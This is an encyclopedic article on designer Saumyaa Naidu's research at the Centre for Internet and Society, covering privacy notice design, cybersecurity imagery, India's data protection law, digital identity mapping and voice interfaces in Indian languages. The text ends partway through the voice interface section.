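# Saumyaa Naidu: design and technology policy research at the Centre for Internet and Society

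## Design background and the move to technology policy, 2010–2018

Saumyaa Naidu is an Indian designer and researcher who studies how the design of digital products affects their users. Most of her published work has appeared since 2018 through the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru. It covers companies' privacy notices, stock images in news about hacking, digital identity systems, voice interfaces in Indian languages, and graphics shared on social media during protests.

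Naidu's portfolio page lists thirteen items, dated 2018 to 2024, under the heading "Design and Digital Technology". They are essays and research reports, plus a podcast, a workshop and an exhibit. A second heading, "Cultural Studies", has one entry, the Heritage Info-Maps Project of 2010–2014, described as "Graphical reconstruction of the monuments in Delhi".

### Training and positions

The public record of Naidu's career before CIS is thin. The earliest job title comes from Padmaparna Ghosh's July 2013 press article *Capital Idea*, which lists Naidu as a "content designer and design researcher" at Design Route, a branding and information design firm in New Delhi. The next dated record is from almost five years later, when CIS posted Naidu's essay *Design Concerns in Creating Privacy Notices* on 29 May 2018.

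From then on, her title hardly changed. Naidu moderated a panel in September 2018, and her account of it describes her as "a designer and researcher" at CIS. Her 2019 event notice, *Cybersecurity Visuals Media Handbook*, uses the same words. A speaker biography for Mozilla Festival's *Making Voices Heard* (2021) adds that her job was to critically examine the role of design in digital products and services. The credits of Naidu's design brief, also titled *Making Voices Heard*, reflect both parts of her title, listing her for research and writing and for the report's layout.

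The portfolio and these biographies do not mention a degree, a design school or when Naidu joined or left CIS, and they do not cover the years between 2014 and 2018. She is not on the CIS staff list of June 2024.

### The heritage maps

The portfolio entry for the Heritage Info-Maps names no firm or client, but its dates and subject match those of a series of folding maps by Design Route. According to Ghosh's article, Naidu was on the team that made them.

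The idea came from the firm's founder, Satvinder Singh Channey. After a guided tour of the Qutub Complex, the site of the Qutub Minar tower, he found that he had mixed up its dynasties and buildings. He reasoned that if a graphic designer could not picture the site's history from a spoken tour, other tourists would probably struggle too. Delhi's historic sites are also hard to follow because successive dynasties built beside and on top of older structures, so visitors see the remains of several periods at once. Erosion, damage and subsidence have since removed much of the evidence.

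Design Route drew the whole of each complex from above, as it might once have stood, and called the results "conjectural reconstructions". They combined 3-D illustrations with short texts, marked where present-day paths depart from old ones, and had a key to the dynasties and kings along the bottom. The text followed no fixed order, so that casual visitors could read any part and more serious ones could keep reading. For Jantar Mantar, a group of giant astronomical instruments, the designers added a small pop-up model to show how some of them worked. Praduman Kumar Sharma, a former professor at the National Museum Institute, helped with the research.

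Some of the maps' content survives in *Map my Delhi*, a write-up by the city guide LBB. One structure at Jantar Mantar, for example, slopes at an angle equal to Delhi's latitude, which makes it parallel to the Earth's axis. At Hauz Khas, a complex with a madrasa (an Islamic college), the height of the enclosure wall suggests that its builders wanted to mark a boundary and did not expect an attack.

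In 2013 Naidu worked on a map of the Red Fort, the Mughal palace complex, and she mostly described its sources to Ghosh. The team began with books and a drawing of the fort by Gordon Sanderson. They based much of the map on the drawing, but its scale was too small to show the details of minor buildings, and they needed exact measurements. The designers therefore went to the Archaeological Survey of India (ASI), the government body that looks after monuments, and to the National Archives. The archives had older plans, but these were simplified maps of Shahjahanabad, the Mughal city to which the fort belonged. They showed the city better than the fort, which they depicted poorly, although their details about its structure were useful. The team found more description in old travellers' accounts.

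The team had the least information about the zenana, the women's quarters. The building is completely destroyed and was reputedly a labyrinth. No traveller had described or drawn it, because outside visitors could not enter. The team eventually found maps that the ASI had compiled and took the layout from those.

Naidu told Ghosh that the hardest part was imagining life in another period while thinking in contemporary terms, and said of reconstruction that "even if it is conjectural, it needs logic". That rule is sensible, but a 3-D rendering can still mislead because it gives a guessed wall the same crisp finish as a measured one. Channey cautioned that the maps were not a definitive history of any monument. Neither Ghosh nor LBB mentions any marking on the maps that distinguishes guessed walls from measured ones.

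The work was slow and earned little. Each map took almost a year, the Hauz Khas draft had reached its thirtieth version by mid-2013, and the firm often put the project aside for paying jobs. The ASI sold the first map, of the Qutub Complex, at the site for a year. Ghosh reports that it did well there, but there is no other evidence of how visitors received it. When LBB wrote about the series, shops in Delhi were selling the Qutub, Jantar Mantar and Hauz Khas maps for 300 rupees each. The Red Fort map had not yet come out, and it is unclear whether it ever did.

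### A policy organisation with designers on its staff

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) does very different work from a branding studio. It describes its work as interdisciplinary research on the internet and digital technologies "from policy and academic perspectives". Its subjects include digital accessibility for people with disabilities, copyright, open data, telecommunications reform, privacy and cybersecurity. It has offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi. Krishna's *CIS Team*, a collection of staff biographies, lists many lawyers and engineers, and some social scientists. Besides research reports, CIS writes formal responses to government proposals. In March 2025, for instance, it published comments on India's draft data protection rules and on a government report about AI governance.

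At least part of CIS's funding is tied to specific projects. A grant from Omidyar Network India paid for the digital identity research that the Centre for Internet and Society (2019) announced in May 2019, with Naidu on the project team. Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the study of voice interfaces. CIS also asks the public for donations to a permanent fund for the institution. According to the dates in Naidu's portfolio, the identity and voice projects were her longest at CIS, so what she studied there depended to some extent on what outside funders would support.

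Naidu's first essay there gives the most direct explanation of why such an organisation would want a designer. Privacy rules commonly rely on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or refuse. A lawyer can check whether the notice contains everything the law requires. But people see the notice on a phone screen, usually while trying to do something else, and Naidu argues that its design is essential to whether they read and understand it. Someone who does neither gets no protection from the policy, however good its terms. An organisation that cares about a privacy rule's effect as well as its wording therefore has to consider how the notice is designed.

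She does so using terms from the design profession. *Communication design* is the design of text, images and layout so that people can understand and use information. The heritage maps are an example on paper. Digital products also involve user experience (UX) and user interface (UI) design, which designers often write together as UI/UX. On the Centre for Internet and Society website, Naidu defined UX design as broadly about creating a logical flow between steps in a digital system, and UI design as giving each screen or page a consistent visual language.

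In an app for booking train tickets, the UX designer decides that the traveller picks the stations first, then the train, then enters the passengers' names and pays, and what happens if the traveller goes back to change the date. The UI designer decides how each screen looks, keeping the continue button the same colour and in the same place throughout. Communication design helps the traveller understand things such as the difference between a confirmed seat and a place on the waiting list. Each of these can be good or bad independently of the others, so a beautifully drawn screen may still appear at the wrong step, and a clear sentence may be hard to read in tiny grey type.

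If the app also asks for access to the traveller's location, the same choices become questions of privacy policy. They determine whether the request comes before or after payment, whether "refuse" is as easy to see as "allow", and whether the text explains what the location is for.

In a post about privacy notices, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) called for involving designers early, so that their decisions would cover research, content and the organisation of information as well as appearance. CIS took a similar approach to its own research in May 2019, when it invited the designer Dinesh Korjan to its Delhi office for a two-day workshop on systems thinking in design, as a step towards a method for studying digital identity. Naidu was not the only designer at CIS, whose 2024 staff list includes Yatharth, a design researcher who trained at the National Institute of Design in Ahmedabad.

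### The panel on open knowledge

A few months after her first privacy essay, Naidu took part in a design event, the Wikigraphists Bootcamp India. CIS and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, held it from 28 to 30 September 2018 at the School of Design of Ambedkar University Delhi. According to Meta-Wiki's *Wikigraphists Bootcamp (2018 India)*, the organisers wanted a group of people in India who could take up requests from Wikimedia volunteers for diagrams, maps and redrawn images. Most of the training was in Inkscape, a free drawing program.

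Naidu moderated a panel there and wrote the full account of it, which her portfolio dates to 2019. She asked the panel three questions: how academic material on design moves to and from open knowledge projects, how working designers might take part, and what design schools could do. The account gives the panellists' answers at length but none of Naidu's own remarks during the discussion. She gives her view in the introduction and conclusion, writing that design has worked in "a closed paradigm", in which the process, resources and products are largely proprietary, and that designers need to become more sensitive to open access.

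The panellists mostly agreed, but they saw obstacles. Suchitra Balasubrahmanyan, dean of the School of Design, said designers commonly believe that they own the knowledge they produce and that their living depends on it, so openness would require the profession to imagine itself differently. Pooja Saxena, a typeface designer, found that her students were happy to use free work but guarded about their own, and careless about crediting others. She had tried open-source illustration software several times but had always gone back to proprietary software. She compromised by saving her work in formats that other programs can edit.

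Saxena also gave the best example of the benefits of open design. Subhashish Panigrahi, a colleague of Naidu's at CIS, wanted to set up a Wikipedia in Santhali, which has more than six million speakers. Its script, Ol Chiki, had no font that met Unicode, the standard computers use to encode text. CIS's Access to Knowledge programme paid for one, and Saxena drew it. The script is less than a hundred years old and few documents show how its letters should look, so her team sent feedback forms to Santhali readers, corrected the letters and asked again, several times. She said designers learn to show only finished work, but her team could not have finished this font without showing it to readers first. The case addresses part of Balasubrahmanyan's worry, since Saxena was paid and the font is free. But the work depended on CIS's funding, so it doesn't show how a designer without a patron could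 make a living.

Naidu drew on this side of the discussion in her conclusion. She argued that openness can extend to the whole design process, from identifying a need and gathering data to the end product. She mentioned co-design and participatory design, in which future users help shape the design.

The third panellist, the naturalist and long-time Wikipedia contributor Shyamal, complained that little visual material about India's monuments, places and maps was available online. He urged designers to release their drawings, even rough or discarded ones, under open licences. Design Route does not appear in the account, but the heritage maps were the sort of material he meant, and Delhi shops sold them on paper. CIS, by contrast, publishes its work under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, unless it specifies otherwise.

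## Privacy notices, cybersecurity images and the data protection bill, 2018–2020

In May 2018, Naidu published the essay *Design Concerns in Creating Privacy Notices* on the Centre for Internet and Society website. It starts from research showing that people mostly ignore privacy notices, which companies issue largely to comply with the law. Naidu argues that an unread policy protects nobody, and so examines how companies present their notices. She returned to this argument in several later projects.

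### What informed consent requires

Naidu uses a six-component model from *Informed Consent by Design*, a paper by Batya Friedman, Peyina Lin and Jessica Miller, to describe what a good notice would achieve. People are informed if the system tells them what it does with their data (disclosure) and they understand it (comprehension). They consent if nobody forces or manipulates them (voluntariness), they are capable of making the decision (competence) and they have a clear chance to say yes or no (agreement). The last component, minimal distraction, means that all this should happen without overwhelming people or diverting them from what they came to do.

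A long legal text may achieve only disclosure. A pre-ticked "Allow" box does not obtain agreement, because the company records consent even though the user has done nothing. Naidu classes such defaults as dark patterns, interface designs that push users towards a choice they did not intend to make. She says designers often follow them as trends without questioning the consequences for users.

Timing also affects whether people read a privacy notice. Someone who opens a taxi app wants a taxi, so they treat a notice at that moment as an obstacle and dismiss it. Even fewer people will look for a notice on a separate website.

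Naidu then reviews the privacy notices of several large companies. Apple and Twitter published long blocks of text with little colour or contrast to distinguish types of content. Neither had a table of contents, so readers could not tell how many sections there were or skip to the one they needed. Facebook did better, with a side menu that listed the sections, but the menu disappeared as the reader scrolled down. Uber had made booking a ride simple, but its privacy page appeared undesigned. Apple and LinkedIn opened their notices by saying how much they respected privacy, which Naidu reads as an invitation to trust the company and skip the rest. LinkedIn also had a video, but it introduced the notice and promoted the platform instead of explaining the policy.

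She is just as critical of icons that only decorate. The online tool iubenda puts icons beside the headings of its policy summaries, which makes the summaries more inviting but no quicker to read. She prefers the KnowPrivacy project's icons, which show at a glance which types of data a site collects or shares, so people can compare services.

Indian companies' privacy notices were less well designed. Those of Swiggy (food delivery), 99acres (property listings) and Paytm (payments) were plain text with no clear hierarchy or navigation. The taxi company Ola linked to a PDF.

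This is one designer's reading of a few privacy notices as they stood in 2018. Naidu cites some outside support, a 2015 analysis by the Center for Plain Language that rated Google's and Facebook's notices as more accessible than those of Apple, Uber and Twitter. But that analysis was about plain language, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from layout.

### The sample notice

Naidu's main recommendation is a layered notice, in which people see a little information first and can go deeper if they want. The idea was not new, and she credits earlier work for it. Her contribution was a set of sample screens, with placeholder text, that show how the layers could fit together:

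- **A fixed icon** accompanies every privacy message, so that users know at once what the message is about. It should suggest caution. Clicking on it can open a side panel that explains the privacy implications of what the user has been doing.
- **A very short notice** appears when an action is about to lead to the collection or sharing of data. In the general scheme that Naidu cites, this layer says who is collecting the information, what they will mainly use it for and how to contact them. The "Allow" and "Don't Allow" buttons should have equal prominence.
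- **A summary** lets people see quickly how the policy will affect them. It covers what the company collects, how it uses and shares the data, and what choices the user has, possibly with a diagram of where the data go. The topics follow the same order as in the full text and use the same words.
- **A navigation menu** lists the topics of the full notice and stays visible as the reader scrolls, which fixes the fault in Facebook's version.
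- **The full text** contains everything the law requires, with headings that make its structure clear.

Under this scheme, for example, a food delivery app would request access to a customer's contacts when the customer tries to send a meal to a friend, and the request would explain why the app needs them. From there, the customer could go to the part of the full notice that says how long the company keeps the contacts.

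The design is sensible, but Naidu reports no user trial, so it is unclear whether people would understand more or choose differently. A cautionary icon that appears with every request might also lose its effect as people get used to it. She presents the screens as a guide and says each system would need its own version.

She points designers of such a version to a 2015 framework by Florian Schaub and colleagues, which sorts the options by timing, channel, modality and control. For example, a notice can appear at setup, just before data collection, at regular intervals or on demand. Naidu adds that users differ in their privacy preferences. Designers already invent personas, or typical users, to plan an interface, and she suggests giving these personas privacy preferences too.

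Naidu reports that most communication designers consider privacy notices outside their expertise and feel they have little say because the company has already made most of the decisions. She partly agrees, writing that designers can do a lot at the level of the interface but that "the issues of privacy are much deeper". She proposes bringing designers in early and giving the profession a code of ethics. Neither would help much at a company that profits from a pre-ticked box, since the designer works for that company. Better design also can't make consent voluntary if people who refuse have to go without the service.

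### Cigarette warnings and nudges

In a June 2018 Bloomberg article, B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge who was leading the drafting of India's data protection law, asked whether consent forms should carry pictorial warnings like those on cigarette packets. He worried that many Indians could not read forms written in English.

Naidu replied in *Use of Visuals and Nudges in Privacy Notices*, also on the Centre for Internet and Society website. She welcomed the interest in visuals but doubted the comparison with cigarette warnings. It is debatable whether those warnings work, and manufacturers can treat printing them as the end of their responsibility. Smoking is also obviously harmful, and not smoking is obviously the better choice. The harms of data collection are harder to show, especially when a company later reuses the data for another purpose, and people reasonably differ in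 how much they want to share.

A cigarette warning is a nudge, a design that steers people towards a choice without removing the others. Naidu uses the economist Alessandro Acquisti's distinction between strong paternalism, usability and nudges. A strongly paternalistic rule takes the choice away. A usability approach makes privacy settings easy to find and change. A nudge, or "soft" paternalism, goes further than usability by making the secure setting the default, which users can still switch off.

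Naidu sees value in nudges, such as telling users how many people would be able to see their data. But a pre-ticked "Allow" box uses the same technique, and she does not settle who decides what is good for the user. A private default is probably safer for most people, because someone who ignores the setting won't share data by accident.

### How Indian users meet cookie banners

*Nobody should control the end user* (Athar, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 428 Indian internet users, conducted in May and June 2024, about cookie banners, the pop-ups through which websites ask permission to track visitors. These banners resemble the very short notice in Naidu's scheme.

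Half of the respondents said the "Reject" button was difficult or very difficult to find, while 21% said so of "Accept". About 68% thought that banners did not explain clearly what cookies were for. The researchers also showed people screenshots of real banners and asked what they would do:

| Banner | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Buttons for both consent and refusal | "Do not consent" 45%; close the banner 34%; "Consent" 11% |
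| No refusal button, and no way to close it | "Agree and Close" 46%; leave the site 30%; "Learn More" 24% |
| No refusal button, but possible to close or ignore | Close the banner 42%; accept 30%; ignore it 28% |

These figures fit Naidu's view that the design of a notice affects what people agree to. But they don't isolate the effect of a refusal button, because the banners came from different websites and had different wording.

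The survey also shows that a better button would solve only part of the problem. Of the 197 people who said they always reject cookies, only 107 chose "Do not consent" when they had the option. Another 60 would have closed the banner, and 13 would have pressed "Consent". At least 37% of all respondents believed that websites do not track or profile people. These respondents need an explanation more than a clearer button, which supports Naidu's emphasis on comprehension, though it's unclear whether her summaries and diagrams would provide it.

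Athar and colleagues recruited volunteer respondents through social media, emails to universities and their own networks. Just over half lived in one state, Uttar Pradesh, and more than a third had a background in engineering. Leaving out the Uttar Pradesh responses barely changed the pattern. But the survey provides little evidence about the people Srikrishna had in mind, who struggle to read the notice at all. It also recorded how people said they would act, rather than their actual behaviour.

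### Pictures of hackers

Naidu ended the essay on nudges by suggesting that the discussion of visuals be extended from privacy to security. CIS did this in a workshop with the design collective Design Beku on 15 November 2018. Participants looked at the pictures that news sites, stock libraries and Wikimedia Commons use for cybersecurity. Most showed silhouettes of men in hoodies, binary code, locks and shields, in dark blues and greens.

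Bathija, Ray Murray and Naidu report in *A Critical Look at the Visual Representation of Cybersecurity* that the participants thought these pictures were misleading as well as dull. A lock and key gives the wrong idea of what is being protected and how a breach happens. The masked intruder suggests that the system was very secure and fell only to a sophisticated attack, when it may have been badly protected. Pictures of devices without people make the threat seem remote. Women were rare and tended to appear as cheerful coders or faceless figures with laptops. Almost nothing reflected life in India or elsewhere in the Global South.

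Two illustrators, Paulanthony George and Roshan Shakeel, sketched the alternatives. One of Shakeel's drawings showed disinformation as a message that grows more distorted the further it gets from its source. George drew a day in the life of an Indian hacker, to make hacking look normal and call attention to people who search for security flaws to get them fixed. The participants also asked how a picture could be specific to India without reducing the country to a cliché, but did not find an answer.

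The workshop led to a handbook for the media. Naidu and Basu (2019) describe in *Introducing the Cybersecurity Visuals Media Handbook* how CIS sampled a year of coverage in Indian and foreign publications, including Livemint, Scroll and the Economist. They found that opinion pieces on international agreements, on who was behind a cyberattack and on the Pegasus spyware all had very similar illustrations. CIS chose seven subjects from the coverage, including misinformation, ethical hacking and internet shutdowns, and wrote short definitions for the designers.

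Naidu and Basu argue that vague pictures make cybersecurity look like a matter for distant experts, which discourages ordinary people from taking part in decisions about it. They also argue that such pictures weaken the articles they accompany, because readers often get their first idea of the subject from the picture. Both claims are plausible, but neither the post nor the workshop report tests them on readers.

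Padmini Ray Murray and Paulanthony George of Design Beku conceived, wrote and designed the handbook, and its credits include thanks to Naidu, Shweta Mohandas and Arindrajit Basu of CIS for "constant inputs". It is a panorama of connected illustrations, with an interactive version and two for print. The designers first planned to abandon the old symbols completely, but kept the keys, locks, hoodies and lines of code, taking them out of context or changing their scale to expose the assumptions behind them. Cybersecurity has few objects that anyone can draw, so a picture without a padlock may not look like cybersecurity. Picture editors also need a single image that readers will recognise, and a panorama does not meet that need well.

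Stock photography has since begun to move in the direction the workshop wanted, though no evidence links the change to the handbook. In its undated guide *Cybersecurity*, Getty Images calls the hooded hacker old-fashioned and says its bestselling images are becoming more colourful and human.

### The phone number exhibit

In 2020 Naidu and Mohandas developed the concept and did the research for *Your Phone Number is Not Only Yours*, an exhibit meant to explain data flows to the general public. It was part of The Glass Room, a touring exhibition about technology and privacy by the non-profit Tactical Tech that has appeared in libraries, schools, museums and metro stations. Sweden's development agency supported the exhibit.

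The exhibit shows how a phone number can travel from the services a person uses to third parties they may not know about. It resembles the diagram of data flows that Naidu had recommended for privacy notices, but it covers many services at once and no company controls its content. Exhibition visitors also have time to look at it, which people signing up for an app usually don't. The exhibit is available as a poster and a video. MOD., a museum in Adelaide, lists the video in *Do you want to improve privacy?* among the animations in its own Glass Room show.

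### Turning a bill into screens

The government introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament, on 11 December 2019. Eleven months later, in *The PDP Bill 2019 Through the Lens of Privacy by Design* (2020), Naidu, Akash Sheshadri, Shweta Mohandas and Pranav M Bidare worked out what the bill would mean for the screens people use.

In the 1990s, Ann Cavoukian proposed privacy by design, the principle that privacy protection should be built into a system from the start. The bill required every data fiduciary (an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to prepare a privacy by design policy. One passage of the paper says the regulator had to certify the policy, but another says certification was compulsory only for firms that wanted to join a government testing scheme.

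The most practical part of the paper turns the bill's requirements into interface features. It mostly describes the provisions by subject and cites only clause 7, on notice, by number.

| Provision of the bill | What the interface would need |
|---|---|
| Notice when a company collects data | A full notice at sign-up that stays available, plus a pop-up whenever the user does something that requires personal data |
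| Free, informed, specific and clear consent that people can withdraw | Separate choices for separate purposes, no pre-ticked boxes, a simple way to refuse tracking and settings that are easy to reach |
| Explicit consent for sensitive data | A separate request that explains what the data are and what harm could follow |
| The right to check what data a company holds and obtain a copy | A clear email or in-app message with the data or a summary |
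| Notice of a data breach, if the regulator decides that users should know | A plain-language alert, visually distinct from other messages, that gives the type of data, the number of people affected, the consequences and what to do next |

The bill listed more than a dozen things companies would have to tell users, including how long they would keep the data, whether it would leave India and how to complain. Naidu and colleagues put the complete list in the sign-up notice, with sections and summaries. The pop-up included only what mattered at that moment: the purpose, the type of data, who would receive it and what would happen if the user refused. On a smartwatch, it would show the critical points and send users to a website for the rest.

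They went further than the bill in two ways. They suggested that users could hear of a breach at the same time as the regulator, and they wanted companies to show their data trust score, a rating given by an auditor, before anyone signed up. They compared the score to app store ratings, which people use to choose between services. The comparison is good because a score takes far less reading than a policy, though it would only help where people had a real alternative.

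Language was another gap, as the bill required notices in several languages only "where necessary and practicable". The paper cites a study of 48 Indian financial technology companies, only two of which had a privacy policy in an Indian language. The authors therefore called for visual notices for people who cannot read and audio prompts for people with disabilities. Mohandas and Naidu later returned to spoken notices in their work on voice interfaces.

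Their main criticism was that the bill did not directly address dark patterns. Such designs remained common in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. A later study of website consent pop-ups found that most made refusing much harder than accepting. In the study's field experiment, removing the refusal button from the first page made people more likely to consent, while adding more detailed controls there made them less likely to. The experiment is stronger evidence that design changes decisions than anything in the 2018 essay, although it doesn't show that people understood what they chose.

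The paper is also franker than the essay about the limits of consent. The authors accept that many services give users no real option to refuse, and that people often prefer a short-term benefit to long-term privacy even when they know the risks. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Susser's proposal to separate notice from consent, since a notice can still alert people to their rights, and help campaigners hold companies to account, when nobody has a meaningful choice. They also discuss other researchers' proposal to add friction, a deliberate pause that makes users think. Friction is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay's goal of minimal distraction, and the authors do not explain when one should take priority over the other. Their own proposals would also send people many messages.

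### The law that followed

According to the timeline in EY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025), a parliamentary committee presented a new version of the bill in December 2021. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and replaced it with a shorter one, which Parliament passed in August 2023 as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The detailed rules followed in November 2025.

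The Act dropped several features the paper had relied on, including the privacy by design policy, the data trust score and the separate category of sensitive data. In other respects it is closer to what Naidu and her co-authors wanted. Companies must let people read a notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and must report a breach to affected users as well as the regulator. There is no evidence that the paper influenced either change.

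Rule 3, *Notice given by Data Fiduciary to Data Principal*, sets out what a notice must contain. People must be able to understand the notice without reading anything else, such as a company's terms and conditions. It must use clear and plain language to itemise the personal data and state the purpose of processing it and the goods or services involved. It must also provide a link through which people can withdraw consent, exercise their rights or complain. This list is much shorter than the 2019 bill's, which should make a readable notice easier to design. The rule does not prescribe a layout, icons or layers. It takes effect on 13 May 2027, and until then older rules under the Information Technology Act govern privacy policies.

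IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 the government began accepting applications from companies that want to become consent managers under the new system. These companies will run platforms where people can give, review and withdraw consent to different organisations' use of their data. The 2019 bill had a similar idea, and the paper expressed hope that it would bring these choices together in one place. Consent managers will be accountable to the people whose data are involved, but they will still have to design the screens on which those people give or refuse consent.

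## Digital identity and voice interfaces, 2019–2022

In May 2019, CIS announced a project on national identity systems, which few people can do without. Naidu worked on it with Amber Sinha, Shruti Trikanad, Sumandro Chattapadhyay, Sunil Abraham and Yesha Paul.

Many governments were introducing digital ID systems, which identify people or confirm who they are electronically, partly because of a UN goal that everyone should have a legal identity by 2030. Fears about privacy and exclusion had already led to campaigns and lawsuits in India, Kenya, Jamaica and the United Kingdom. The Centre for Internet and Society, allied with institutes in Brazil and Kenya, planned to study what governments wanted from these systems, which technical choices would serve those aims and how to judge whether a use of digital ID was legitimate.

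### Mapping identity systems

Naidu's portfolio lists a mapping of digital ID systems in Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and Estonia, dated 2019–2021, which took "a systems thinking approach". Systems thinking means studying what each part of something does and how the parts affect one another. It was the subject of Dinesh Korjan's 2019 workshop at CIS. A systems map of an ID scheme would typically use lines to connect the offices that hold people's data, the laws that govern them, the services that ask for ID and the people who need those services. The UK and Estonia maps were published by October 2020. The portfolio does not name Naidu's collaborators on the maps or explain how they divided the work.

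Other researchers have used maps for similar reasons. In *The politics of digital identity*, Schoemaker and Kirk introduce a mapping tool that the research firm Caribou Digital was developing for aid and civil society organisations. The tool was meant to show how groups such as women, girls and refugees miss out on identification and what the organisations involved want, neither of which a diagram of the databases alone would show.

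*Digital Identity in Nigeria* (Okunoye, 2023) is a case study of the country's system, written for CIS and Research ICT Africa. It is separate from the mapping, and its credits do not include Naidu.

Nigeria had tried to introduce a national ID twice before. The first attempt, in 1978, failed after 18 months. In the second, a contractor, Sagem, enrolled 52.6 million people and issued 37.3 million cards, which cost the government about $237 million. The government shelved the scheme in 2006 amid bribery allegations and a dispute over the contract. Only Sagem's staff could operate the system, so for the third attempt Nigeria's identity commission insisted that foreign partners pass their expertise on to its staff.

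The third scheme began in 2007 and had enrolled 56 million of Nigeria's 200 million people by June 2021. Each person gives fingerprints and receives an 11-digit number. Since January 2019 Nigerians have needed the number for services such as passports, driving licences and pension plans. The government also wants to use it to connect existing databases for banking, health insurance and elections. Enrolment is free and the commission accepts 16 kinds of supporting document, which should help people to sign up. But anyone who can't enrol may lose access to several services at once.

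The 2007 Act also lets the commission share people's data without their consent for purposes set out in a regulation, so the list of recipients can grow without a new Act. A map connecting the enrolment centre to the passport office, the pension funds and these other recipients would make both risks easy to see.

### The decision guide and the podcast

CIS also made a guide for people planning a digital ID system, and Naidu lists its design among her work for 2022. According to the entry *Digital Identities Decision Guide* in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, it is a toolkit to help different parties make informed decisions about proposed systems.

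*Governing ID*, by Bhandari, Trikanad and Sinha, divides the project's evaluation framework into three groups of tests. Under the rule of law tests, an evaluator checks whether a valid law authorises the system, who may use it for what purpose, and how people can seek redress. The rights tests cover how much data the system collects, who can access it, whom the system excludes and whether it is mandatory. The risk tests cover whether the government has assessed the possible harms and prepared for them. Pooja Saxena, the typeface designer from the 2018 panel, designed the publication.

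Okunoye applied these tests to a system that was already running. A planner who applies them in advance can still change the design, for instance by deciding not to make the ID compulsory for pensions. Privacy by design follows the same reasoning, which matches Naidu's earlier advice to bring designers in at the start. Neither her portfolio nor the directory mentions a government that has used the guide.

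On 6 October 2020, CIS released "Identity by Design", a podcast episode in which Naidu and Saxena discussed the design side of the project with their colleague Pranav M B. The Centre for Internet and Society's *In Flux* (2020) argues in its description of the episode that it is important to examine the policies behind ID systems, but also to understand how the systems are designed. Naidu's portfolio calls the episode a reflection on using design approaches in policy research. Neither description reports her conclusions about how well those approaches worked.

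### The Making Voices Heard project

Naidu's other long project in these years was about voice interfaces, which people operate by speaking. CIS thought these interfaces could open the internet to people who have trouble reading or typing, or who can't find services in their own language. In its project announcement, CIS said it would study which voice interfaces existed in Indian languages, how they affected privacy and how accessible they were to people with disabilities. It also planned to examine where these concerns conflict. For example, better speech recognition requires many voice recordings, and collecting them might reduce people's privacy.

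The project's original team was Shweta Mohandas, Naidu, Puthiya Purayil Sneha and Sumandro Chattapadhyay. By the time the final report launched, Deepika Nandagudi Srinivasa, Divya Pinheiro and Sweta Bisht had joined Mohandas and Naidu as researchers. Sneha and Chattapadhyay planned the study and contributed to the research. Kruthika N.S. drew the illustrations, and Naidu designed the website, which Chattapadhyay and Pranav M Bidare built. The report has a visual map of 23 voice interfaces and technologies, a literature survey, three case studies, a policy brief and a design brief.

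Bisht and Srinivasa helped Naidu research the design brief, which is the most detailed work on an AI-based product under her name. Her portfolio lists no texts or talks on human-centred AI or on explainability (making an AI system's decisions understandable to the people they affect).

The brief rests mainly on interviews with people who make voice products. Naidu names seven:

- Preeti Sheokand, a conversation designer at Symphony AI
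- Kumar Rangarajan and Vinayak Jhunjhunwala of Slang Labs, which sells a voice layer that companies can add to their apps
- Jai Nanavati, co-founder of Navana Tech, which had worked on a voice-based banking app
- Keshav Prawasi, co-founder of Niki, an app for tasks such as paying bills
- Akshay Kore of Observe.ai, who had worked on Microsoft's assistant Cortana
- Megan Branson, formerly of Common Voice, Mozilla's project to collect donated voice recordings

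They are well placed to explain how the industry works, but much less able to judge how well its products serve people. The companies described their own research, and the brief includes no interviews with users. Mozilla also paid for the study while running one of the projects in it, Common Voice. The brief presents Common Voice favourably, perhaps deservedly, but includes no assessment of it from outside Mozilla.

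### How the companies studied users

The companies had done a lot of research. Prawasi said that Niki's team had spent about 30,000 hours over three years talking to the app's users. The team also travelled to smaller cities in Rajasthan, including Ajmer and Pushkar, to watch how people used YouTube and WhatsApp. They then built prototypes, tested tasks such as bill payment and noted when people relied most on voice.

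Slang Labs worked with the Srishti Manipal Institute, a design school in Bengaluru. The researchers asked more than 50 people, including shopkeepers and passers-by at bus stops, how they would tell a device to do something. They interviewed ten people for one to two hours each. They conducted the research in Hindi and English, so it revealed little about speakers of other Indian languages. Navana Tech tested people and sorted its audience into five groups by literacy and experience with technology.

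Common Voice's team started with paper prototypes. Most people were willing to donate recordings of their voices, though the team had assumed they would want something in return. People also wanted to know why anyone needed the recordings. An early version of the site therefore let visitors "teach" a robot to understand speech by reading sentences to it.

These studies complicate Kore's claim in the brief that one advantage of voice is that people need not learn anything new, since they can simply ask. Navana Tech found that people needed more direction to get through its audio-based app, so it gave each button both an icon and a spoken prompt. People may find it natural to ask a question but still not know what an unfamiliar app can do.

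Kore's advice on when to use voice is more convincing. Voice suits people whose hands are busy, such as drivers and cooks, and tasks that otherwise take several taps, such as setting an alarm. It works badly in noisy places and for text that needs a lot of editing. People may also not want to discuss their health with a machine, especially in public.

### Why AI conversation is probabilistic

An old-fashioned telephone menu is deterministic, so pressing 2 for account balances always leads to account balances. Sheokand explained that a conversation with an AI system is probabilistic. The system estimates what the speaker most likely said and meant, and the designer cannot be sure in advance what the result will be.

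Naidu illustrates this with "pair" and "pear", which sound the same, so the system has to use context to tell them apart. In a food delivery app, "pear" takes precedence because it is the better guess. But an app that always chose "pear" would get an order for a pair of samosas wrong.

Designers deal with this uncertainty by starting from the intent, which is what the speaker wants to do. Sheokand also plans for what she calls "hygiene intents", the steps needed along the way, such as signing in and selecting items when buying groceries. She then designs a path for each way the system might understand what the person says. Jhunjhunwala recommended that the system confirm commands aloud, and that designers plan for phrases it mishears or doesn't hear.

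Rangarajan pointed out that people using a touchscreen can choose only from the options in front of them, but they can say anything to a voice interface. The app therefore has to tell them when a request is beyond its scope. Nanavati preferred a chat-based interface for banks, which may offer 20 to 30 services, because people can't remember that many options when they hear them read out.

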